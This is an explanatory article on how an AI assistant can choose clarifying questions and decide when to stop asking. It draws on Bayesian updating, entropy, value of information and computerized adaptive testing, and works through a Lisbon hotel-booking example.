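# Adaptive questioning: how an AI assistant can choose its clarifying questions and know when to stop

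## What an assistant must decide before it asks

An AI assistant is a program, usually built on a large language model, that answers requests in ordinary language and carries out tasks such as booking travel or editing files. People seldom tell it everything that matters to them. An *underspecified request* leaves out information the assistant needs to do what the user wants. A *clarifying question* is one the assistant asks, before or during the task, to learn what the user wants. Adaptive questioning means choosing each question based on the answers so far, and stopping when another question would not be worth the trouble. Its rules come largely from adaptive testing, where a computer picks each exam question from the candidate's earlier answers, and from decision theory, the mathematics of choosing under uncertainty.

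It is hard to count how often requests leave something out, because only the user knows what is missing. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) looked for such omissions in two weeks of conversations between three junior researchers and a deep research agent, an assistant that searches the literature and writes a long report with citations. They compared the first and last wordings of queries that the researchers had reworded after seeing an answer. In 176 of 203 pairs, the last wording contained information that the first lacked. The share is probably lower for requests in general, since people tend to reword a query when the first answer disappoints them.

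### One request, four goals

Take the request "Book me a hotel in Lisbon for the conference." Suppose the assistant has found the dates and the venue in the user's calendar. It still does not know which part of the city the user prefers, or whether the user wants breakfast. Those two unknowns give four possible *user goals*, a user goal being what the user wants from the task, unstated preferences included. Suppose the assistant gives them these probabilities:

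| | With breakfast | Without breakfast | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near the venue | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Old town | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Total | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

Two hotels have a room available, one in each area, and both sell breakfast at the desk. If the assistant picks the wrong area, the user is in the wrong part of Lisbon for the whole stay, but if it leaves out breakfast and the user wanted it, the user can still buy it there.

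The assistant has three options. The first is to guess, which here means booking the hotel near the venue and ending the conversation. The area will be right seven times in ten. Language models are fairly good at filling such gaps. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that models met 41.1% of unstated requirements by default. But underspecified prompts were twice as likely as fuller ones to give worse results after a change of model or wording. An assistant can also guess without any sign of having noticed the gap, which was the most common behaviour among the three research agents that Wen and colleagues tested.

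The second option is to ask a question, such as "Near the venue or in the old town?" The answer will usually lead to a better booking, but asking causes a delay and takes some of the user's attention.

The assistant can also act first and wait for a *correction*, in which the user puts right a wrong guess. For example, it books the hotel near the venue, shows the user the booking, and changes it if the user objects. This works well if the room is refundable and the user reads the confirmation. If the hotel keeps the money, the assistant is only guessing. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) point out that earlier work on clarification mostly assumed the conversation ends when the assistant acts, and so left corrections out of the comparison. In their model, the assistant weighs asking now against acting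 now with a chance of correction, taking into account the burden each would place on the user.

Even before language models, assistants had to decide whether to act, ask or do nothing. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, a Microsoft program that read a user's incoming email and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. Depending on that probability and the drawbacks of each option, LookOut did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment. For illustration, suppose opening the calendar scores 1 if the user wanted it and 0 if not, doing nothing scores the reverse, and asking scores 0.8 either way. If the probability is *p*, opening the calendar scores *p* on average and doing nothing scores 1 − *p*. LookOut then gets the highest average score by doing nothing when *p* is below 0.2, asking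 when it is between 0.2 and 0.8, and opening the calendar when it is above 0.8.

Suppose an unwanted calendar is easy to close, so that it scores 0.5. Acting is then worth 0.5 + 0.5*p*, and the upper threshold falls from 0.8 to 0.6. The assistant has less reason to ask when mistakes do less harm, which is one reason Horvitz advised designers to limit the harm from poor guesses. When LookOut could not determine the day of a meeting, it showed the user the whole week. In the hotel example, a refundable booking similarly limits the harm from a wrong guess.

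### Whether to ask, what to ask, when to stop

Choosing among the options takes three decisions, and the first is whether to ask at all. In one scenario from *DelegationBench* (2026), a set of tests of when assistants should check with the user before acting, the user says "Move the final report into the Archive folder", and the computer holds two files called final_report.pdf, both edited that day. Nothing in the request favours either file, so the assistant should clearly ask. The Lisbon request is less clear-cut, because a booking near the venue would suit most users who might have sent it.

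If the assistant decides to ask, it must choose among possible questions, such as ones about the area, breakfast, the price, the size of the bed or the view. Two common ways to score them are *expected information gain*, which is how much the answer would reduce the assistant's uncertainty on average, and *value of information*, which is how much the answer would improve the outcome of the task on average. The question that scores highest can differ between the two.

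After each answer, the assistant must decide whether to ask another question, because asking more can make the result worse. *Asking What Matters* (2026) studied software tasks in which a model questioned a simulated user before any coding began, and found that performance often levelled off or fell as the number of questions grew.

### How an answer changes a belief

The assistant's *belief* is the set of probabilities in the table, which it gives to the possible user goals. The term implies nothing about an inner life. The belief is called the *prior* before an answer and the *posterior* after it, and Bayes' rule is used to calculate the posterior from the prior. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003), the new probability of a hypothesis equals its old probability multiplied by how well the hypothesis predicts the evidence.

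Suppose the assistant asks about the area and the user says "old town". People misread questions and make slips, so suppose that such answers are right 90% of the time, whichever area the user wants. A user who wants the old town then says so with probability 0.9, and a user who wants to be near the venue says "old town" with probability 0.1. Multiply each prior by the matching figure, then divide by the total so that the results add up to 1:

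| Goal | Prior | Chance of the answer "old town" | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near the venue, with breakfast | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| Near the venue, without | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| Old town, without | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.53 |
| Old town, with breakfast | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.26 |
| Total | 1.0 | | 0.34 | 1.00 |

The probability of the old town rises from 0.30 to 0.27/0.34, or about 0.79. It stays below 0.9 because the prior was below 0.5. The probability that the user wants breakfast falls from 0.50 to 0.38, although the assistant never asked about it, because in this prior people who like the old town are less likely to want breakfast.

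The same calculation is quicker in odds. The prior odds that the user wants the old town are 3 to 7. The answer is nine times as likely from someone who wants the old town as from someone who does not, so the new odds are 27 to 7. A second, independent answer that favored the old town as strongly would raise the odds to 243 to 7, a probability of 0.97. Repeating the same question would raise them less, because a user who misread it once may well misread it again.

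With a real request, the assistant must estimate what the user's possible goals are and how probable each one is. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues have a language model list several guesses at what the user wants, five in one experiment, and then score how well each guess fits the conversation so far. They avoid taking probabilities directly from the model because those numbers often change with typing errors and the length of the text. Everything the assistant computes afterwards depends on these estimates. If a goal is missing from the list, the user's answers can't make it more probable unless the model adds it later.

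### Measuring uncertainty in bits

To compare questions by what they teach, the assistant needs a single number for how uncertain a belief is. The usual one is *entropy*, which Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, defined as H = −Σ *p* log *p*. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit. Entropy is zero only when one possibility is certain, and it is highest when all possibilities are equally likely. Four equally likely goals have an entropy of 2 bits. The four Lisbon goals are somewhat uneven, and come to

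0.529 + 0.521 + 0.464 + 0.332 ≈ 1.85 bits.

The entropy can be understood through a guessing game in which one player picks a goal at random according to the probabilities and the other has to find it with yes/no questions. *Twenty (simple) questions* (Dagan, Filmus and colleagues, 2016) describes the classic result that the best strategy needs, on average, at least as many questions as the entropy, but fewer than the entropy plus one. For Lisbon, the best strategy starts with the most likely goal, "Near the venue, with breakfast?", which identifies the goal 40% of the time. If the answer is no, the next question is "Near the venue, without?", and if that is also no, a third question separates the two old-town goals. This takes 1.9 questions on average, compared with exactly 2 for asking about the area and then about breakfast.

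The game assumes truthful answers. If answers are right 90% of the time, hearing "old town" reduces the entropy only from 1.85 to 1.67 bits, because the answer contradicts what the assistant thought likely. Entropy also doesn't measure how much a mistake would matter. Breakfast, at fifty-fifty, has one bit of entropy on its own and the area has 0.88, but only a mistake about the area would spoil the trip.

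### Missing facts, preferences, and preferences not yet formed

The venue of the conference is a fact about the task, with one correct value that the assistant can look up or get from someone who knows. Whether the user likes to stay in the old town is a preference about how the task is done, and usually only the user can supply it. Wen and colleagues found both kinds of gap in their researchers' first queries. Of the 176 incomplete queries, 45% lacked scope, such as a period or a population, 37% lacked a precise technical term, and 33% lacked a preference about the answer, with some lacking more than one. When the team removed such details from complete queries, removing scope or terms lowered the quality of the reports more consistently than removing preferences. However, the scores mostly measured how well a report covered the expected content, so they may miss some of what a user loses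 when a report is in the wrong form.

A missing fact can matter a great deal or not at all. Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, built 43 planning tasks in which an operator, played by a person or a simulated user, knows facts that are missing from the assistant's records. In a task about planning rides, one such fact is that vehicle 1 must be back by 10:00, and another is that vehicle 2 must be back by 10:40. A solver shows that the first fact changes the best plan and the second does not, although they sound equally important. Breakfast in Lisbon is close to the second case.

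The calculation with Bayes' rule assumed that the user already had a goal, so an answer could be right or wrong about it. But some users have never thought about where in Lisbon to stay, and their answer is a *constructed preference*, which a person forms while answering. For them, "right 90% of the time" has no clear meaning, because they had no earlier preference for the answer to match. Experiments often avoid this problem by giving participants a goal. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) asked 76 participants to get an assistant to reproduce a picture that stayed in view throughout. They acknowledge that people who delegate real work may have uncertain or changing preferences, and may want the assistant to make some of the decisions.

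### Where the evidence comes from

Five kinds of evidence bear on these decisions. Theory can prove which question is best and when to stop, given the probabilities and penalties, but it cannot supply those numbers for a real user. Many experiments use a *simulated user*, a language model with a hidden goal and instructions to answer questions as a user would. Researchers can then run thousands of conversations and check each result against the goal, though the findings depend on how well the model imitates people. Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored tasks, compare current assistants on equal terms but often rely on simulated users too. Usage records contain real requests but usually don't show what the user wanted. Studies with people can measure effort, satisfaction and changes of mind. *Is That Clear?* (2026), for example, compared an assistant that asked clarifying questions with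 one that did not, and planted mistakes in some of the responses. Such studies tend to be short and cover few tasks.

Tang and colleagues measured how much a simulated user can differ from real people. They ran the same planning assistant on 22 tasks with 19 human participants and with an ordinary simulated user. After a wrong plan, 43% of people's replies left out the fact that would have corrected it, compared with 7% of the simulated user's replies. The assistant's first plans were unworkable in 48.5% of runs with the simulated user and 32.9% of runs with people. After revisions, the figures were 6.1% and 7.6%, a difference based on a handful of sessions.

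## Theory from adaptive testing: choosing the next item and ending the test

For more than half a century, test designers have worked on a simpler form of the assistant's problem, which is to learn one thing about a person, such as a candidate's ability, from as few questions as possible. Their main tool is the computerized adaptive test, whose questions they call *items*. The US licensing exam for nurses is one such test (Han, 2018, *Components of the item selection algorithm in computerized adaptive testing*). The rules of adaptive testing assume conditions that a conversation with an assistant only partly meets, so they may not fully carry over.

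### The steps of an adaptive test

An adaptive test needs a calibrated *item bank*, a set of items whose properties the designers have estimated from many earlier test-takers' answers. Ability is a number, written θ (theta), on a scale where the average person is usually at 0 and the standard deviation is 1.

The computer normally starts with an estimate of 0 for a new candidate's level because it has no data on them yet. It picks the item expected to reveal most about someone at that level, presents it, and revises the estimate after the answer. Then it checks a stopping rule and either ends the test or picks another item.

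Tests commonly revise the estimate in one of two ways. Maximum likelihood finds the θ that makes the answers so far most probable. After a single correct answer, it gives no finite estimate, because a higher θ always makes that answer more probable. Bayesian scoring avoids this problem by starting from a prior, usually a bell curve around 0, and updating it with the same rule used for the four Lisbon probabilities. According to Han, operational tests often use Bayesian scoring early on and maximum likelihood for the final score.

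### How much an item reveals

An item response model gives the probability *P* that a person at θ answers an item correctly. The two-parameter version is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b))).

The difficulty *b* is the ability at which a person has an even chance. The discrimination *a* sets how steeply the chance rises around that point. (Han's version multiplies *a* by 1.702, which only changes its scale.)

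*Fisher information* measures how well an answer separates people just above a given θ from people just below it. It is the square of the curve's slope divided by P(1 − P), the variance of a right-or-wrong answer. The slope of this curve is aP(1 − P), so the information comes to a²P(1 − P). For someone at θ = 0, three items compare as follows:

| Item | a | b | Chance of a correct answer | Information |
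|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Sharp | 2 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Hard | 2 | 1.5 | 0.05 | 0.18 |

The hard item discriminates as steeply as the sharp one, but an average candidate will almost certainly get it wrong, so a wrong answer reveals little. For that candidate, the hard item gives less information than the blunt one. An assistant wastes a question in the same way if it asks someone travelling alone whether they need a room for six.

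Suppose the candidate answers the sharp item correctly. With the bell-curve prior, the estimate rises from 0 to 0.61, and its standard error (the typical size of the remaining error) falls from 1 to 0.80. At 0.61, the hard item provides 0.49 units of information and the blunt one 0.23, so the hard item now comes next.

### Choosing the next item

The *maximum information* rule selects the item with the most information at the current estimate. It is simple and works well once the estimate is good, but early in the test the estimate is poor. With a standard error of 0.80, the candidate whose estimate is 0.61 could easily be at −0.2 or 1.4. Sorrel, Barrada and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting cognitive diagnosis computerized adaptive testing item selection rules*, point out that Fisher information only describes how well an item separates neighbouring abilities. It may be the wrong measure while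 distant abilities are still possible.

A Bayesian rule uses the whole belief instead. For each item, it computes the posterior variance after a correct answer and after an incorrect one, averages the two weighted by the probability of each answer, and picks the item with the lowest average. Before the first answer, the variance is 1. The sharp item would reduce it to 0.63 on average, the hard item to 0.79 and the blunt item to 0.83. The hard item therefore beats the blunt one here, although it has less information at θ = 0. About 13% of candidates would get the hard item right, which would raise their estimate to 1.2. If the belief later narrows around 0, the blunt item becomes better than the hard one again.

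*Kullback-Leibler information* gets at the same problem by comparing abilities that may be far apart. For two abilities, it measures how differently people at each would answer an item:

K = P₀ log(P₀/P₁) + (1 − P₀) log((1 − P₀)/(1 − P₁)),

where P₀ and P₁ are their chances of a correct answer. Between θ = 0 and θ = 2, the hard item scores 1.07 and the blunt item 0.43, using natural logarithms. The rule usually compares the current estimate with every other ability, giving more weight to the more plausible ones.

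Sorrel and colleagues also tried a version that compares all pairs of abilities and needs no current estimate. In simulated tests of up to 20 items, it improved accuracy, but different people received more of the same items. The differences between the rules shrank as the test went on. An assistant that asks two or three questions stays in the early stage, so the weakness of maximum information matters more for it than for a long exam.

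### Ending the test

The simplest stopping rule is to end the test after a fixed number of items, which gives everyone the same workload. However, this rule measures people less accurately if their level is far from that of most items in the bank.

A *standard error threshold* stops the test once the estimate is precise enough. Each item adds information, and the standard error is roughly one divided by the square root of the total. A standard error of 0.3 therefore needs 1/0.09, or 11.1 units of information. If the estimate stays at 0, reaching that total takes 12 sharp items, 45 blunt ones or 62 hard ones.

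Each further gain in precision takes more questions. *Development of a Computerized Adaptive Test for Problematic Mobile Phone Use* replayed the answers of 885 people under several thresholds:

| Standard error at which the test stopped | Average number of items | Correlation with the score from the whole bank |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.07 | 0.93 |
| 0.4 | 6.93 | 0.95 |
| 0.3 | 14.27 | 0.97 |

Sometimes no remaining item can improve the estimate much, so a *minimum information* rule ends the test when every unused item would add less than a set amount of information. This rule is useful for health questionnaires, whose items mostly describe symptoms. People without symptoms answer "never" to everything, so the standard error stays high, and under a precision rule the test continues until it reaches the maximum number of items.

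Luijten, Schalet and colleagues (2025) tested a related rule in *Reducing patient burden of PROMs in healthcare through advanced computerized adaptive testing*. They replayed more than 3,000 real tests taken by Dutch children and teenagers, but also stopped each test if the latest answer had barely lowered the standard error. The average anxiety test fell from 9.98 items to 5.58, and the average depression test from 8.13 to 4.79. But for those who reported no symptoms, anxiety scores moved by an average of 3.2 points and depression scores by 4.3, on a scale with a standard deviation of 10 where a difference of about 3 can matter clinically.

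Amagai, Kaat and colleagues (2025), in *Customizing Computerized Adaptive Test Stopping Rules for Clinical Settings*, were less satisfied with a rule that stops the test when gains are small. Combining it with a shorter maximum length and a stricter precision target cut the average test from 7.9 items to 6.1, but the share of scores with low reliability rose by 3 to 5 percentage points. They preferred a version that kept the shorter maximum and dropped the small-gains rule. Their simulated people were spread evenly from θ = −4 to 4, so extreme cases were far more common than among real patients. Both studies still suggest that stopping early does most harm to people whom the item bank already measures badly.

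An assistant can face the same situation when a user has no strong view. If the user answers "I don't mind" to every question about the hotel, an assistant that must be certain of the user's taste before it stops will keep asking. A minimum gain rule would let it stop and book the room.

Often the test only has to put someone into a category, such as pass or fail. The *sequential probability ratio test*, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, compares two abilities, one on each side of the boundary. After each answer, it updates the ratio of the probability of the answers so far at the higher ability to their probability at the lower one. If the abilities are 0.5 and −0.5 and the test uses sharp items at difficulty 0, a person at 0.5 gets each item right 73% of the time and a person at −0.5 gets it right 27% of the time. Each correct answer therefore multiplies the ratio by 2.72, and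 each wrong answer divides it by 2.72. If the examiners accept a 5% risk of error at either ability, the test stops when the ratio passes 0.95/0.05 = 19 or falls below 1/19, which happens once the numbers of correct and wrong answers differ by three.

A candidate at 0.5 needs about six items on average, one at 2 needs slightly more than three, and one exactly on the boundary needs nine. Choosing an area of Lisbon is the same kind of decision. An answer that is nine times as likely from one type of user as from the other doesn't reach the limit of 19, but two such independent answers would bring the ratio to 81.

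Another way to classify people is to stop when the confidence interval around the estimate lies wholly inside one category. *Applying Computer Adaptive Testing to Optimize Online Assessment of Suicidal Behavior* used a 99% interval and limited the test to six of the questionnaire's 19 items, so that people without suicidal thoughts would not have to answer them all. Han notes that for pass/fail decisions, a fixed test with items aimed at the boundary can be more efficient than an adaptive one. An assistant with only one decision to settle may likewise do best with one well-aimed question prepared in advance.

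None of these rules weighs the value of another answer against its cost to the person, as decision theory does.

### Coverage, overuse and differences between groups

Choosing items only by how informative they are may draw most of a test from one topic. *Content balancing* prevents this. A five-item test might need one item from arithmetic, two from algebra and two from geometry, and the computer picks the most informative item within the topic that is due. An assistant could use a similar constraint to cover dates, budget and location before it asks a third question about the room. Examiners balance topics to make tests comparable across candidates, whereas an assistant would do it to avoid missing something important.

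*Exposure control* limits how often the test uses each item, usually by making selection partly random. In a simulation by Han with 400 items and 2,000 test-takers, selecting items by maximum information alone never used more than half the bank and used the items with high discrimination far too often. In an exam, candidates could memorize those items and pass them on. Han considers exposure control unnecessary for medical questionnaires and personality measures. Most clarifying questions are similar, since users gain nothing by preparing for them. But an assistant that always asks the same questions never learns how well the others work, which is a reason to vary them occasionally.

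People with the same θ can also have different chances of giving a particular answer because they belong to different groups, which is called *differential item functioning*. Suppose an item with *a* = 2 has a difficulty of 0 for native speakers and 0.5 for everyone else, because of an idiom in its wording. At θ = 0, native speakers get it right half the time and the others 27% of the time. A test that ignores this difference will underestimate θ for non-native speakers.

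An assistant faces this risk when it asks whether a report should be "technical". A statistician and a novice may both say yes but want very different reports. Test designers find such items by comparing the answers of people from different groups who have similar scores on the rest of the test. They can then drop the item or give it separate parameters for each group. To find such questions, an assistant would need records of many users' answers and some independent evidence of what those users wanted.

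### How many questions adaptive tests save

Weiss and Şahin (2024), in *Computerized Adaptive Testing*, report that adaptive tests can be at least 50% shorter than fixed ones without losing precision. Their most striking example is a 2008 study by Gibbons and colleagues, in which an adaptive version of a 616-item psychiatric questionnaire used about 30 items on average and took 22 minutes instead of 115. Its scores correlated at 0.93 with those from the full questionnaire.

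Savings on that scale require a long questionnaire. In *Computerized Adaptive Testing for Ideal Point Personality Assessment*, McMillan (2019) describes an earlier study in which choosing four items adaptively from banks of eight gave no appreciable advantage over a well-designed fixed set of four. For many requests, an assistant has only a few sensible questions to ask, so choosing them adaptively may be little better than using a good fixed list.

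Comparing tests of equal length separates the benefit of choosing items well from that of asking fewer. *Leveraging computerized adaptive testing for cost-effective evaluation of large language models* (2026) made this comparison in a simulation with a bank of 2,815 medical items. Fifty items chosen by maximum information gave an error of 0.40, which was smaller than the error from 50 chosen at random but larger than the 0.10 from the whole bank.

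These tests mostly use fixed answer options, but *TestAgent* (Yu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) describes a conversational one. A language model turns each item into a conversational question and scores the reply, and an ordinary selection rule picks the next item. If the reply is off-topic, contradictory or too vague to score, the model asks a similar question. It also checks for guesses, deliberately misleading answers and unsupported confidence. To calibrate the items, the team had GPT-4 play different kinds of test-takers and fitted the item parameters to its answers.

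In simulations, TestAgent needed 20% fewer questions on average than the ordinary rules to reach the same error. This figure deserves some caution because the simulations treated the estimate from a person's answers to the whole bank as their "true" ability. TestAgent brought only a small benefit in predicting answers the test had not used, where most of the improvement over random questions came from ordinary adaptive selection. After five questions from a mental health questionnaire, random selection predicted 54.7% of those answers correctly, Kullback-Leibler selection 60.5%, and maximum information 60.0%. Adding TestAgent lowered the Kullback-Leibler figure to 60.0% and raised the maximum information figure to 60.8%.

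Yu and colleagues also asked 50 volunteers to take both TestAgent and a traditional version of the Myers-Briggs personality test, and to rate each from 1 to 5. They preferred TestAgent for accuracy, fluency, interaction and speed, though the statistical evidence was weakest for accuracy. The volunteers themselves judged accuracy by how well the result matched their actual situation, so the ratings are better evidence that the test is pleasant than that it is correct. The team also examined 50 failed interactions. The model made up content in its replies or summaries in 34% of them, and dropped its role as tester in 28%.

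Scoring a reply as right or wrong, or on a scale, discards much of the information in it. Feng, Scarlatos and colleagues (2026) tried to use more of that information in *CodeGENCAT*, an adaptive test for programming students. They trained a language model to write the code that a student with a given level of knowledge would probably write. The system generates several such answers to each candidate question, then picks a question by one of three measures: how uncertain the model's prediction of the student's success is, how varied the answers are, or how much Fisher information they carry.

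The team measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a method ranks a correct answer above an incorrect one, where guessing scores 0.5. After the first question on a set of Java exercises, picking by variety scored 0.707, against 0.664 for the best older method. After 20 questions, the best version scored 0.790 and the best older method 0.788. On a set of Python exercises, the lead after one question was under 0.01, and an older method was ahead after 20. Looking at whole answers seems to help most when the student has answered few questions, which is encouraging for assistants. But the system has to generate several answers for every candidate question while students wait.

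### Which assumptions hold for an assistant

Calibration is the hardest condition to meet. *A Computerized Adaptive Test for the Knowledge of Effective Parenting Test–Internalizing Module* (2026) used answers from 1,000 people to calibrate a bank of 22 items. Han warns that a test with fewer than 100 takers a year may never gather enough answers to build a usable bank. A company could perhaps calibrate stock questions about budget or format, which thousands of users answer, but when an assistant writes a new question, such as which of two files to move, there are no earlier answers to calibrate it with.

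The assistant must then guess how reliable an answer is, and a bad guess can make its probabilities badly wrong. In the Lisbon example, assuming that the answer "old town" is right 90% of the time raises the probability of the old town to 0.79. If the answer is really right only 70% of the time, the probability should rise only to 0.50, so the assistant would be fairly confident when it should be undecided. TestAgent's approach of calibrating on a language model's answers produces reliability estimates with little effort, but they are only as good as the model's imitation of people.

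Tests also measure few things at a time, and they get longer when they measure more. *Initial Development of a Multidimensional Computerized Adaptive Test for Intensive Longitudinal Assessment* (2025) describes a test of suicide risk that covers 14 domains and asks at least one question from each in every session. A trip may involve nearly as many separate preferences, and few users would accept 14 questions about a hotel. An assistant can ask fewer questions when preferences are correlated, as when an answer about the area of Lisbon also changed the probability that the user wanted breakfast. It could also start from what it learned on the user's last trip, just as the suicide risk test starts each later session from the previous session's estimates.

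Precision is also harder to track when a test measures several dimensions. *Working mechanism of a multidimensional computerized adaptive test for fatigue* describes a patient whose standard error rose again after meeting the threshold. An assistant that stops the first time it seems sure enough could stop too soon.

The models assume that θ stays the same throughout the test, which is reasonable for half an hour of arithmetic. But a user may change their mind, or form a preference for the first time, when the assistant's question tells them that the old town is a long ride from the venue. Earlier answers then describe a preference the user no longer has. If the assistant keeps averaging them in, its estimate will look more and more precise while it moves further from what the user now wants.

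Finally, adaptive testing depends on honest effort. Exam candidates have a reason to try hard, though some guess. Users have little reason to mislead an assistant that is working for them, but they may pick the first option to finish the questions sooner. TestAgent asks again when an answer looks suspicious, which is sensible in an assessment, but a user who answered carelessly out of impatience will probably not welcome a second question on the same subject.

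### When people disagree from both sides

The two-parameter model assumes that a higher θ always makes a correct answer more likely. This fits ability, since someone who can solve hard equations can normally solve easy ones too, but it fits many preferences badly. If an assistant asks users whether they would be happy with a hotel at €150 a night, some will say no because it is too expensive, and others because they want something more luxurious.

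*Ideal-point models* are built for such answers. Each item has a position on the scale, and the probability of agreement is highest for people at that position and falls on both sides. McMillan's example is the statement "I am sometimes on time", which both very punctual and very unpunctual people reject. The information curve has two peaks, one on each side of the item, and drops to zero exactly at the item's position, where a small change in a person's position hardly changes the probability of agreement. So the maximum information rule will not pick the item that describes the person best.

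Suppose the assistant thinks budgets of €80, €150 and €300 are equally likely. Users with a budget of €150 accept a €150 hotel 90% of the time, and the others accept it 10% of the time. After a "no", the probability of €150 falls from 0.33 to 0.05, and the other two rise to 0.47 each, so the assistant still can't tell whether the budget is lower or higher. If it summarizes its belief as one average position on a scale from cheap to luxurious, that average stays in the middle, which the answer has almost ruled out. A test that picks the next item using that average would keep asking about mid-priced hotels.

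McMillan's remedy is to begin with two or three items spread across the scale and adapt only after the person has answered them. McMillan tested this by using 1,724 people's answers to 111 statements about conscientiousness to simulate adaptive tests of 6 and 12 items. Starting with a small group of items mattered more than any other design feature. The adaptive tests estimated people's positions more accurately than fixed tests of the same length, but were no better at identifying who fell below a hiring cut-off.

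An assistant therefore has reason to show a cheap and an expensive hotel together at the start, or to ask, "Would you rather pay less than €150, or more?" A single reply to that question shows which side of €150 the user prefers and so rules out most prices on the other side.

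## Theory from decision-making: information gained and value to the task

An adaptive test is designed to measure a person accurately, but an assistant needs accuracy only where it improves the result for the user. The assistant can use decision theory to quantify that improvement and compare it with the burden of the question.

For the Lisbon request, a simple score is 1 if the assistant books a hotel in the area the user wants and 0 if it doesn't. Breakfast doesn't affect the score, because the user can buy it at the desk. If the assistant asks nothing, its best choice is the hotel near the venue, which scores 0.7 on average.

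### Expected information gain

The statistician Dennis Lindley introduced expected information gain in 1956, in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*. It is the average fall in entropy that a question brings:

EIG(q) = H(b) − Σ P(a) H(bₐ).

Here *q* is the question, *b* is the assistant's current belief, and H(b) is the entropy of that belief. Each possible answer *a* has a probability P(a) and would lead to a posterior bₐ. The sum Σ is over all possible answers.

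Assuming truthful answers, the assistant starts with 1.85 bits of uncertainty. If it asks about breakfast, a "yes" leaves probabilities of 0.8 for the venue and 0.2 for the old town, or 0.72 bits, and a "no" leaves 0.6 and 0.4, or 0.97 bits. The two answers are equally likely, so 0.85 bits remain on average and the question gains 1 bit. Asking about the area gains 0.88 bits and leaves 0.97 on average, all of it uncertainty about breakfast. An assistant that follows this measure therefore asks about breakfast first.

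*Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (Rainforth, Foster and colleagues, 2023) gives an equivalent formula that is often easier to use: the entropy of the answer minus the entropy it would still have if the assistant knew the goal. If the user answers a yes/no question truthfully, knowing the goal would leave no entropy in the answer, so the information gained is exactly the entropy of the answer. If the user answers at random, the assistant can't predict the answer but learns nothing from it, because knowing the goal wouldn't make the answer any easier to predict.

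Lindley designed the measure for experiments that aim to gain knowledge about the world, and expressly not for reaching decisions. Ranking the breakfast question first is therefore not a mathematical error, but the assistant needs a different measure to choose questions that help it book a hotel.

### Value of information

Decision analysts developed the value of information in the 1960s. Ronald Howard gave the idea its name, and Raiffa and Schlaifer, in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (first published in 1961), set out to apply probability and utility to the economics of sampling. For a question *q*,

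VOI(q) = Σ P(a) max E[U(d, g) | a] − max E[U(d, g)].

Here *d* is an action the assistant could take, *g* is the user's goal, and U(d, g) is the score of that action for that goal. E is the average over the assistant's belief, and "| a" means the belief after the answer *a*. Each max means the assistant takes the action with the highest average score. The formula subtracts the score the assistant can expect by acting now from the score it can expect by acting after the answer.

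The probability that the user wants to be near the venue rises from 0.7 to 0.8 if they want breakfast and falls to 0.6 if they don't. The assistant books near the venue in both cases, and its average score stays at (0.8 + 0.6)/2 = 0.7, so asking about breakfast is worth 0. If the assistant asks about the area and gets a truthful answer, it always books correctly. This raises its average score from 0.7 to 1.0, so asking about the area is worth 0.3.

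Information gain is a special case of value. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues show that the two are equal if the assistant's task is only to state its belief and its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the user's true goal.

Information gain has the advantage of needing no scores. To calculate value, the assistant must know how much each mistake matters, and it may be wrong about that. Suppose the hotel sells breakfast only in advance, and a mistake about it would take 0.4 off the score. The breakfast question is then worth 0.2, because the assistant would otherwise guess wrong half the time.

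### Unreliable answers

Suppose users give the right answer about the area 90% of the time. The assistant then hears "near the venue" with probability 0.66, so the answer has an entropy of 0.92 bits. Even if the assistant already knew the goal, the answer would have an entropy of 0.47 bits, because the user might answer wrongly. The assistant gains the difference, about 0.46 bits, by asking. It books whichever area the user names and is right 90% of the time, so the question is worth 0.2.

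At 70% reliability, the question still gains 0.10 bits but has no value to the task. After the answer "old town", the two areas are equally likely, so the assistant may as well book near the venue, as it would have done without asking. In this example, an answer is worth its reliability minus 0.7, or nothing if that is negative, so asking helps only if the user's answer is more reliable than the assistant's own guess.

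| Question | Information gain (bits) | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Breakfast, truthful answer | 1.00 | 0 |
| Area, truthful answer | 0.88 | 0.3 |
| Area, 90% reliable | 0.46 | 0.2 |
| Area, 70% reliable | 0.10 | 0 |

### When the next question costs more than it brings

Suppose asking a question lowers the score by *c*. Asking it and then acting brings the current best score plus VOI − *c*, while acting now brings only the current best score. The assistant should therefore ask only while the VOI of the best remaining question exceeds its penalty *c*. Boutilier (2002), in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, includes in this penalty the user's mental effort and time, and the computing that the answer requires.

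Suppose the user would accept a five-point drop in the chance of getting the right area to avoid a question, so the assistant asks only questions worth more than 0.05. At 90% reliability the area question is worth 0.2, so the assistant asks it. If the answer is "near the venue", as expected, the probability of that area rises to 0.95. A second answer of the same reliability could not change the booking, even if it pointed the other way, so the assistant stops. If the answer is the more surprising "old town", the probability of the old town is only 0.79. A second, independent answer would raise the expected score to 0.90, a gain of 0.11, so the assistant asks again, perhaps whether the user would mind a long ride each morning.

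Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000), in *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*, use a related quantity, the *expected loss*, to decide when to stop. This is how much worse the assistant's current choice is, on average, than the choice it would make if it knew the goal. In the Lisbon example, it starts at 0.3 and falls to 0.045 after the answer "near the venue". No series of questions can gain more than the expected loss, so once it falls below the cost of a single question, the assistant can stop without examining the remaining questions.

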